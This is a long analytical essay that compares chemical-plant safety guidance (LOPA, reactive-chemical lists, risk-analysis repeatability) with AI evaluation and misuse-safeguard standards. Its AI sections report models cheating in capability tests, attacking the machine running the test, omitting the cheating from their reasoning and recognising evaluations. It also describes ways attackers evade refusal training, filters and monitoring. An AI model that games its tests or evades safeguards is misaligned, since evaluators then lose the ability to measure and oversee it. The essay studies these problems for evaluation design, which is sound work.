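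OSHA took its list of reactive chemicals from a 1975 publication of the National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body. The CSB's *Status Change Summary* notes that OSHA included only chemicals in reactivity classes 3 and 4. The list was 17 years old when OSHA issued the rule in 1992.

Updating the list would not have solved the problem. EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* points out that some reactions become dangerous only under the conditions of a particular process, or when two chemicals meet. A list of single substances cannot capture either case. A HAZOP team would do better, because it asks what happens when the cooling stops, whatever chemicals the reactor contains.

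More than half the incidents fell outside the rules, which is enough to show a serious gap in coverage. Ignorance of the chemistry does not explain the gap, because the information that could have prevented the accident was already public in over 90 per cent of the incidents, according to OSHA's presentation. The share of incidents outside the rules does not show how well the rules worked for the chemicals they covered, which would require knowing how many plants used listed and unlisted chemicals. The 167 incidents are also not a full count, because the Board found that existing records, including OSHA's, were inadequate to establish the number, severity and causes of such incidents.

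OSHA responded by increasing its outreach to industry. The Board welcomed this but still insisted that the rule be revised, as Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals* reported.

A drafter can apply the Board's method before publication by collecting recent failures, including some from organisations outside the committee, and counting how many the draft would have covered.

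### LOPA studies after Buncefield

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded. A task group of regulators and companies suggested layer of protection analysis (LOPA) as a common way to decide how reliable a depot's overfill protection should be. Companies had to finish their assessments by June 2007, according to the United Kingdom Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA, 2008). Regulators checked a sample of the assessments and found fundamental errors.

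The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sent 15 of the studies to its laboratory. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examines seven in detail and tabulates figures from all 15.

Some analysts produced very low frequencies by splitting one event into several errors and multiplying their probabilities. Company A wanted to know how often a tank would overflow because a ship had brought more ethanol than its papers stated. It assumed 14 deliveries a year, a 0.001 chance of excess fuel, a 0.001 chance that an outside inspector would measure the cargo wrongly, and a 0.1 chance that the tank operator would miss the problem:

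14 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0000014 a year

That is once in about 700,000 years. The figure is valid only if the errors are independent, which the reviewers doubted. They also suspected that the company had counted the operator's monitoring again as a protection layer. Removing that layer from the first calculation makes the frequency ten times higher.

Other companies took credit for safeguards that should not have counted. Company G multiplied its estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures, reducing it tenfold. The reviewers wanted both factors removed. Company B put the chance of failing to detect a spill at 0.019, partly by counting a liquid detector and a vapour detector that it had not yet installed. The reviewers would accept no figure below 0.75, about 40 times higher, until the company installed them.

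The most common problem across the 15 studies was that analysts copied figures from tables in the standard IEC 61511 without showing that the figures suited the site. The tables gave suggested ranges, which analysts treated as measurements. Only one study tested how much its result depended on its assumptions, and it varied just one of them. None of the studies explained how the analyst had identified the events that could start an overflow.

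The reviewers worked from documents alone and acknowledged that some of their criticisms might be mistaken. The errors did not always lead to bad decisions, since 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new or replacement overfill system with a formal reliability rating. The other four are more worrying, because three of them, including Company A's, concluded that the existing protection already met the company's target.

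These were mistakes in applying LOPA. The published rules on independence already prohibited double counting, so stricter wording would probably not have prevented it. Chambers and colleagues warned that LOPA looks easier than it is, and called for better training and data as well as better guidance. Later guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, has more than 40 pages on how to apply LOPA to an overflowing tank.

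A committee of a method's most experienced users is badly placed to notice such errors. Its members would learn more by asking companies outside the committee for a dozen finished studies and redoing the calculations. They should also expect people to copy any example figure they print.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Even competent analysts may disagree about the risks of the same plant. The European ASSURANCE project tested this between 1998 and 2001 by asking seven teams from regulators, consultancies, research institutes and a university to analyse the risks of one ammonia store. The teams received the same documents, could visit the site once and shared the answers to their questions. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared the results. The teams used fuller methods of risk analysis than LOPA,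 so the exercise does not establish how repeatable LOPA is.

Six teams estimated how often a set of common accidents would happen. The highest estimate was sometimes more than 10,000 times the lowest. The coordinators then set fixed values for some of the inputs, such as pipe length, and the teams calculated again. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the accidents.

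| Accident | First estimates | With common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch ammonia pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Pressurised storage tank bursts | 26 | 33 |
| Ship's connection to the loading arm fails | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's connection to the loading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement about the pipe arose because the teams had described it differently. Some had assumed 10 metres of pipe and others 900, and they disagreed about how many hours a year it was in use. Using common inputs reduced the disagreement about the truck's connection much less. One team had divided that accident into four causes but could find failure data for only one, so its result depended mostly on its guesses about the other three. The spread grew for the truck's tank because one team's second estimate was more than 600 times its first.

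Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as mostly a factor of 10 to 100, with the truck's connection as the exception. Their own figures look worse, since the highest estimate was still more than 200 times the lowest for four of the 11 accidents.

The teams also disagreed about how far the ammonia would travel. One team calculated that if a pressurised tank burst, a concentration lethal to 1 per cent of people would reach 570 metres, while another calculated 3,800 metres. A local authority deciding where to allow houses would reach very different decisions from these two analyses.

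Some of these differences came from the wording of the scenarios. For the large refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that all the contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one considered only the loss of 40 per cent of the roof. In other cases the science was uncertain. The teams' estimates of how much ammonia evaporates when it spills on water ranged from 8 to 60 per cent.

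The teams agreed much better on priorities. All seven identified the most important hazards, and the six that estimated probabilities broadly agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. The seventh team counted the barriers that would have to fail, without considering how reliable each was. It ranked the burst truck tank among the most likely accidents, whereas the others ranked it least likely.

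The teams in the exercise had less contact with plant staff than they would have had in ordinary work, which probably increased the spread in their results. Their agreement about priorities does not prove them right, since they drew on a common pool of published failure data.

The main fault was poor repeatability. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that anyone who wants to harmonise procedures should first run a comparison like this one. The results can also help a drafter decide what to codify. Here, the teams' methods could support guidance on which hazards to address first, but not a rule that depended on the exact frequency of each accident. Clear definitions and a fixed list of inputs would have removed some of the disagreement before the calculations began.

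### How the faults came to light

| Practice | Fault | What prompted action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson curves | Data | Anacortes and damage at other refineries | 46 years from first publication to the new curve, six of them after the explosion |
| Siting of trailers | Scope | Texas City | Three years from the explosion to the Board's approval of RP 753 |
| Lists of reactive chemicals | Scope | The Morton accident | Ten years from OSHA's rule to the Board's study, after which OSHA chose outreach |
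| LOPA for fuel tanks | Application | The regulator's checks after Buncefield | Two years from the deadline to the published review |
| Numerical risk analysis | Repeatability | A research project | Three years to measure the spread, much of which remained |

This record offers a good defence of written guidance. Because API had published a line marking the "safe" region, the Board could show that the exchanger at Anacortes had failed inside it. If every refinery had relied on its own metallurgist's private judgement, the damage at the four other companies might have looked like unrelated local problems. Publication also created a committee to which companies could report failures, and gave the Board someone to address a recommendation to.

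A correction to shared guidance can also reach many plants. Tesoro changed its inspection procedure in May 2016, three months after the new edition of RP 941, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* on the company. The CSB later noted that a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had moved its contractors' trailers before an explosion there in 2018.

This defence works best when the guidance is specific enough for events to prove it wrong. Damage below a Nelson curve showed that the curve was in the wrong place. The deaths at Texas City could not disprove RP 752 in this way, because BP had chosen its own criteria. The defence is also weaker on the speed of correction. API had the main objections to its curves in writing in 2008 but did not publish a new curve until more equipment had failed and seven people had died.

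These cases cannot show whether plants without written guidance do better or worse. Failures of unwritten habits are harder to find because investigators have no published rule to compare with the accident.

A committee also doesn't have to wait for an accident to make the comparison. The HSE's reviewers found the errors in the fuel depots' calculations by reading them, and the ASSURANCE teams measured their disagreement by analysing a plant that was running normally. An earlier European exercise, listed in the EU's CORDIS database of research projects, had also used an ammonia store. A committee can arrange both kinds of check while its guidance is still a draft.

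## Deciding what can be specified for AI evaluations

A committee that wants to codify AI evaluation can start from the guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. The guide covers only automated evaluations, so it leaves out several kinds of test that judgements of serious danger depend on. This is partly because the Network expected new evaluators to begin with automated tests, but some of the omitted tests also raise problems that nobody has solved.

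### What the Network's guide specifies

An evaluator who follows the guide begins with the objective, because comparing two models and estimating the risk from hackers require different tests. Next, the evaluator defines the construct, the ability the test should measure. If the construct is knowledge of graduate-level chemistry, the evaluator has to say which branches of chemistry count, list what the test omits and keep different skills separate. A question that needs a long calculation tests arithmetic as well as chemistry, so a wrong answer could reflect a weakness in either.

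The evaluator then chooses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method. The evaluator surveys the public benchmarks, reads some of the items and explains how each benchmark relates to the objective. Saturation and contamination are common problems when testing the most capable models. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. It is contaminated when its questions were in a model's training data, which can raise the model's score without any gain in ability.

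The protocol records every operating choice, from the wording of prompts to the scoring rules. Evaluators should score all models in the same way, but whether the prompts should also be identical depends on the objective. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators have to find the prompts and settings that suit it.

This search is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Too little effort understates what the model can do, while too much adjustment on the same items overstates it, just as practising on the actual exam paper inflates a student's mark. The Network recommends dividing the items into three sets: two to five for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent that the evaluator does not look at until the final run.

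The evaluator tries the test on a small scale before the full run, and afterwards keeps the complete logs, along with the model version, the company hosting it, the settings and whether its safeguards were on. Throughout, the evaluator debugs the test by reading transcripts, especially of failures, to find refusals, misread instructions and formatting errors that an average score would not show.

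Nearly all these provisions govern the evaluator's conduct. An outsider can check whether an evaluator saved the logs or kept the final items separate without having to decide whether the model is dangerous. The Network left that decision out of the guide, along with the rest of the interpretation of results. The guide also excludes red-teaming, propensity tests (of what a model tends to do), human uplift studies (of how much it helps people), assessments that need human experts, and tests of agents (models that use tools and take many steps on their own).

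### Where agreement ran out

The members had published eight areas of consensus five months earlier, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most reappear in the guide, including clear objectives and quality checks. Others concern reporting: evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists and consider performance in different languages.

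The same post listed five open questions. Members and industry representatives had not settled what evaluators with limited money should do first, how much they should publish, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test whole AI systems. They also disagreed about whether an evaluation needs a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. Without one, a chemistry benchmark score measures only how well a model answers chemistry questions.

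By July, three institutes had published their own answers to some of these questions. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises their papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about dangerous data and attack methods. France's advised evaluators to first establish which results would change a decision. None of these papers represents a consensus of the Network, and the summary mentions no paper on risk models or report templates.

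The US standards agency, NIST, got a little further on interpretation in its January 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2. The draft sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks in three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide closely follows the first two parts but has no equivalent of the third. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and invites readers to say which practices in the draft are established and which are emerging.

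The question was candid, but the Network's guide refers evaluators to the draft for details at almost every stage without marking which practices fall into which group. A provisional recommendation can gain authority when one committee cites another, even without new evidence.

### What a score of 70 can settle

Suppose that a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 75 per cent or more on a benchmark. A new model answers 70 of 100 items correctly. If the items are a random sample of the questions that matter, the standard error of the score is:

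√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from roughly 61 to 79. The model's long-run success rate could be 65 per cent or 78 per cent, so the test result is not enough to determine whether the developer has to act.

More items would help. The table assumes that the model still scores 70 per cent.

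| Items in the final test | 95 per cent interval | Excludes 75? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 53.6 to 86.4 | No |
| 100 | 61.0 to 79.0 | No |
| 400 | 65.5 to 74.5 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 67.2 to 72.8 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 69.1 to 70.9 | Yes |

The smallest test that would exclude 75 has 323 items. An evaluator who kept only 20 to 30 per cent of a benchmark for the final run would need a benchmark of about 1,100 to 1,600 items. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. But an evaluator could copy them uncritically, as the analysts at Britain's fuel depots copied figures from a standard. The score from a 100-item benchmark would then be based on only 20 or 30 items.

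Repeating a test on the same items does not show how a model would perform on other items. Suppose a model attempts the same 100 items five times and always passes the same 70. Treating its 350 successes in 500 attempts as results from 500 independent items gives an interval of 66% to 74%, which appears to rule out 75%. But the repeats added no information about any other question. In NIST AI 800-3, NIST published a statistical method for estimating accuracy beyond the tested items and demonstrated it with 22 models on three benchmarks. A guide can specify this kind of analysis now, because the statistics do not depend on how anyone interprets the score.

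A larger sample cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose that each question has four possible answers, and that the model knows the answers to 60 per cent of the questions and guesses the rest. It will guess a quarter of the remaining 40 per cent correctly and score 70 per cent. With 10,000 questions, the confidence interval runs from 69 to 71 per cent, so the estimate is precise but ten points too high. Evaluators can correct for simple guessing, but not for a shortcut they have not noticed, so to establish construct validity they need an argument about the content of the questions as well as a calculation.

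Weak elicitation usually leads evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time on a small computing budget but might reach 30 per cent on a larger one. With 1,000 items, the first result would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.6 to 6.4 per cent. A developer with a threshold of 20 per cent would confidently and wrongly conclude that the model was far below it.

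### From a score to a danger

The promise to act at 75 per cent also assumes that someone knows what 75 per cent means, and for most safety benchmarks nobody does. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81 per cent tested only for known risks defined in advance, such as a fixed list of harmful requests. Sixty-eight per cent relied on single exchanges, although people often talk to a model at length and can approach a forbidden subject gradually.

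In 79 per cent of the benchmarks, the main or only result was the pass or failure rate, which gives a rude remark the same weight as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale. In chemical engineering, by contrast, companies set a stricter limit on how often an accident that could kill many people may occur than on how often a minor leak may.

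The proportion is also hard to convert into a rate of harm. If a model complies with 2 per cent of dangerous requests in a test, the harm it causes in use will depend heavily on how many such requests people make and what they do with the answers. In LOPA's terms, a benchmark provides something like the chance of failure per demand, but not the number of demands a year.

Some of these benchmarks may still be useful, because a narrow test can be good evidence for a narrow claim. Counting benchmarks also gives an obscure one the same weight as one that every developer uses. The reviewers propose severity scales and safety margins but don't consider them ready for codification, warning that they could lead to "premature standardization" or be adopted for show. A guide can reasonably require a benchmark's authors to list the risks they did not test, which only 34 per cent had done.

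### Why agents are harder to test

The computing budget matters most for agents, which can use it to plan, check their work and recover from mistakes. Evaluators measure the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In March 2026 the UK institute and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. When the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about a further 8 per cent of the institute's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

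A later analysis, the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, measured the effect of token budgets on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a given reliability, here 80 per cent. One recent model had a horizon of around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and around four hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with the trend in the best models' horizons over the past year about 60 per cent steeper.

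These results are a strong reason to disclose the budget, but a committee cannot use them to decide what the budget should be. Models on a health benchmark stopped improving within the usual limits, and most of the evidence comes from tasks such as hacking and programming, where an agent can check its own work. The institute is still trying to define the minimum budget for an informative test. In the meantime, a guide could require evaluators to run each test with at least two budgets and report whether the score was still rising at the higher one, in which case the score is a lower bound.

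Cheating can inflate the score. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations and analyses the cyber tests in detail. It defines cheating as any action that breaks the task's rules or goes outside its scope, whatever the model's intention. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the machine running the test. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the analysis tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs.

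These are attempts to cheat. The institute's staff read transcripts and, to the best of their knowledge, have kept successful cheats out of published results. But they cannot rely on asking the models, which described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Nor can they rely on the models' written reasoning, which often did not mention the cheating.

Detecting a cheat still leaves the question of how to score it. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its time horizon at 50 per cent reliability. The same set of runs produced three estimates:

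| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The Network's guide recommends ways to prevent and detect cheating, such as cutting off internet access and scanning transcripts, but offers no rule for scoring it. A committee could adopt METR's usual rule for consistency, but the rule may understate a model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Publishing the result under each treatment is safer until someone works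 out which best predicts performance in real use.

Tests of agents can also become obsolete quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. UK AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

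GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's next generation of models solved it in every completed run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its last run, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

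Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models worked with their cyber safeguards off, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The result is therefore better evidence of a jump in ability than of how often an attack on a defended company would succeed. Twelve successes in 12 attempts show only that the model's success rate on this network is above roughly three-quarters, and the test cannot show how much harder the network could be before the model failed.

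A guide that named Zero Energy as the test for dangerous cyber ability would have needed revision almost at once. The Network avoids this problem by telling evaluators to check for saturation without prescribing a benchmark. NIST takes a similar approach in its August 2026 draft, NIST AI 200-2. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft sets out four stages for building an evaluation to suit an organisation's own objectives.

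### Testing tendencies, and testing people

A propensity test can also mislead if the model recognises it, because the model may behave well for that reason and behave differently with real users. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time and the weakest 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three companies' closed model families, the newest model was the best at telling them apart.

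Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it does so unprompted or acts on the recognition. Evidence conflicts on whether recognising a test changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. But when several teams altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test, safety-related behaviour changed. One outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

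There is no settled way to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A set of questions that works well on one model can perform near chance on another. The Network asks evaluators to report anything a model says that suggests it recognises the test, and to discuss how this might affect the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Evaluators can already report such statements, but a report that lists none is weak evidence that the model behaved as it would outside a test.

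Human uplift studies avoid some of these problems because they measure what people achieve. They compare people who use a model with others who have only the usual resources, such as internet search. Suppose 40 per cent of people can complete a laboratory task after searching the internet, and a model raises this to 55 per cent. Researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. They would also have to choose a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, so construct validity would still be a problem. The developer might also replace the model before the study was finished.

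### What to specify, disclose and leave open

Methods for estimating statistical error and keeping records do well on the relevant tests of maturity, because anyone can measure the width of an interval and another team can repeat an analysis from complete logs. Benchmarks do worse because their scores are proxies for dangerous abilities and seldom come with evidence that they predict harm. Evaluators get fairly good feedback about their own mistakes. For example, METR published three incompatible estimates, and the UK institute described a misconfigured task that led a model to attack the institute's testing systems from outside. Evaluators get much less feedback about whether their scores predicted what happened after a model's release.

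On this evidence, a committee could sort the practices as follows:

| Treatment | Practices | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specify now | A written objective and construct; separate items for tuning and for the final score; an interval on every score; complete logs; review of transcripts | An outsider can check them, and the case for them doesn't depend on what a score means |
| Require disclosure only | The computing budget and whether the score was still rising; detected cheating and the result under each way of scoring it; signs that the model recognised the test; risks that the test omits | They can change or limit the conclusion, but nobody knows the right setting or correction |
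| Leave open | Which benchmark to use; what score counts as dangerous; how to correct for test recognition; the design of propensity tests and uplift studies | The methods are changing, or their results have no established link to harm |

Contracts can limit what an evaluator discloses. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. A disclosure rule in a voluntary guide cannot override such a contract, though it could require the evaluator to state that one exists.

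Procedural rules can be worth writing even if nobody can agree on what the results mean, as METR's three estimates show. METR could calculate them only because it had looked for cheating and recorded which runs it affected, and anyone who later finds a better scoring rule can apply it to the same runs. An evaluator who had saved only the final score could not have discovered that it was misleading. Common procedures also remove disagreements that have nothing to do with the science, as when the teams at the ammonia plant adopted the same description of a pipe.

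The reply is weaker for rules that favour one kind of test. The Network itself warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards abilities that software can score easily. A guide that covers only automated tests adds to that pressure, because an evaluator with little money can follow it completely without ever testing an agent. The guide recommends combining several kinds of test but so far gives detailed instructions for only one.

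Leaving the meaning of a score open also lets a developer judge its own risk acceptable, as BP did with the trailers at Texas City. Preregistration, in which evaluators write down and agree on their objectives and methods before they have access to the model, would reduce this danger. The Network describes it as best practice in its glossary but does not make it one of the steps. A committee could require it and add that the developer must state in advance which result would lead it to act. The developer would still choose the threshold, but could not do so unnoticed after seeing the score.

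## Deciding whether AI safeguards can be given a reliability figure

When a developer releases a model that can help someone make a weapon, someone must judge whether its safeguards are good enough. In a chemical plant, engineers can use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the yearly number of dangerous events by the chance that each safeguard fails. For AI, there is "no agreed way to judge" whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Attempting a LOPA for these safeguards can help identify which numbers are missing.

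### A LOPA for one misuse scenario

Take a company that offers an AI assistant over the internet, and a novice who wants its help with a biological weapon. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests. A filter, usually another AI model, reads each answer and blocks dangerous ones. The company also monitors accounts for suspicious patterns and bans some users. With invented figures for attempts, refusal training, the filter and monitoring, in that order, the calculation is:

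100 attempts a year × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year

Every number in this calculation is doubtful. If they are right, a novice would get the help once in 1,000 years, and might still fail in the laboratory.

Nobody knows how many people try, because the company can count the attempts that its safeguards catch but not those that succeed unnoticed. It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks on a route to large-scale harm, but a filter acts on single answers. If each attempt involves 500 requests, the layers face 50,000 demands a year instead of 100, and the same arithmetic gives a dangerous answer every two years.

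The failure rate of refusal training depends on who is asking. A model may refuse nearly every plain request but still comply with those of a skilled adversary. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that the field "currently lacks reliable methods to assess alignment effectiveness", where alignment includes training a model to refuse.

The failure rate of a filter also depends on how strict the company makes it. A stricter filter catches more of the dangerous answers but also blocks more of the harmless ones. If a filter wrongly blocked 1 per cent of a million legitimate biology questions, 10,000 would go unanswered. A claimed failure rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

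Account monitoring is the hardest layer to fit into the calculation. GovAI found that current evaluations concentrate on the model and do not fully cover access controls or monitoring after release. Monitoring may also act too late to count. In LOPA, a layer is credited only if it can prevent the accident by itself and in time, so a ban that follows the decisive answer gets no credit. If monitoring is not credited, the estimate rises tenfold to 0.01 a year.

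### When the layers fail together

Even perfectly accurate figures for each layer would not be enough, because multiplying them assumes that the layers fail independently. As with the two corroded non-return valves, a small overlap in failures can greatly increase the chance that both layers fail. If, leaving monitoring aside, refusal training and the filter each fail 1 per cent of the time, independence would mean that both fail in 0.01 per cent of cases. If the filter instead misses a tenth of the cases that get past refusal training, both fail in 0.1 per cent of cases, which is ten times as often.

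| Share of refusal failures that the filter also misses | Both fail | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 10 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 63 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 200 | 99 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 1 in 100 | Almost certain |

If the two layers were tested separately, each would show a 1 per cent failure rate in every row. A developer can test the filter alone by giving it dangerous answers from a version of the model without refusal training. In real use, though, the filter matters only when refusal training has already failed, and those cases may be unusually hard to recognise. A better test uses only requests that have got past refusal training. Out of 300 such requests, a filter that failed independently of refusal training would miss about three, while the filter in the second row would miss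 about 30.

There are good reasons to expect some dependence. An attacker who disguises a request, or splits it into harmless-looking parts across several accounts, may evade all three layers at once. The filter may be another copy of the model it protects, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, in which case the same request could cause the same error in both. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer trains both the assistant and its filters on newly discovered bypasses. This closes known gaps but leaves both untrained against any method missing from the training data.

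One layer can also weaken another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) raises the possibility that outright refusals lead malicious users to vary their approach, which makes misuse less visible. Refusal training could then lower the success rate of monitoring. LOPA has no term for this effect, which does not arise between industrial safeguards such as a relief valve and an alarm.

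The Forum recommends layers with "uncorrelated failure modes" but gives no test for correlation. It also does not say which combination of safeguards is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resilience to new attacks. In LOPA, a safeguard counts only if it is independent, whereas the Forum treats independence as a design aim. That is reasonable advice to an engineer, but it does not justify multiplying the safeguards' failure rates.

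### Attackers who learn from failure

Using a fixed failure rate also means assuming that earlier challenges to a safeguard do not affect later ones. This is roughly true of a relief valve, because the pressure in a reactor does not rise in a new way after the valve has worked. But an attacker who meets a refusal can change the request and try again, and can reuse and share any method that works.

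Suppose people make ten attempts a day to get past combined safeguards that failed once in 1,000 attempts when tested. At that rate, three or four attempts succeed in a year. Now suppose someone publishes a method that works half the time, everyone adopts it, and the developer needs 30 days to block it. About 150 of the 300 attempts in those 30 days succeed, which raises the failure rate for the whole year to about 4 per cent, some 40 times the tested rate.

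If the developer had blocked the method in three days, there would have been about 15 successes. In this example, the harm depends far more on the speed of the response than on the failure rate before the method appeared, so a guide that covered only that rate would leave out the more important measure.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Testers who find no bypass have still learned something, and a simple calculation gives the limit of what they can claim. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

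*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a claim that a safeguard fails less than 1 per cent of the time needs about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim of 0.01 per cent needs about 30,000. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the 1 per cent claim would then need about 470 trials.

One person would need about 17 years of full-time work to run 30,000 hour-long trials. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) avoids this by testing components separately. If refusal training and the filter were known to be independent, 300 trials of each without a failure could support a combined failure rate of about 0.01 per cent. Otherwise, the developer needs to run all 30,000 trials on the two together. Software can run them quickly, but most would be variations on known attack methods.

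The bound applies only to the kind of attempt tested. If 300 trials consist of ten methods in 30 wordings each, and a method either works in every wording or in none, the testers have sampled only ten methods. They can then rule out only that more than about 26 per cent of such methods work. Even this assumes that the ten are a random sample of the methods attackers will use, and nobody has a list of those methods to sample from.

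Many developers try to compensate by making the test harder than a real attack, giving testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This makes the result for each attempt more conservative, but a small team can still miss a method that one of millions of users finds. The safeguards may also change during the test. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its models every 24 hours, so a test lasting several months would cover dozens of versions and its result would not strictly apply to any of them.

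### Measuring effort instead of failure

Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), propose measuring how long it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to harm. Red team members, who are paid for success, try to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time each person spent. Red team members keep their accounts even when they would have been banned, but the developer adds a time penalty for each ban. A second team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

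An "uplift model" turns this time into an estimate of risk. Suppose a novice needs 20 days with an unprotected assistant to reach a certain chance of success, and evading the safeguards adds 40 days. If experts believe half of all novices would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, the safeguards cut the risk to a fifth. This estimate includes the effect of discouraging people, even though a determined person can defeat the safeguards. LOPA does not capture that effect well because it treats a safeguard as either succeeding or failing.

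The measurements then become evidence in a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, as quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). If a model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer can argue that it is safe for that reason. Otherwise the argument has to rest on the safeguards. In the example, the developer must argue, among other things, that the test requests represent real ones, that the red team is more competent than the novices, and that the company will correct a dangerous deployment within a month.

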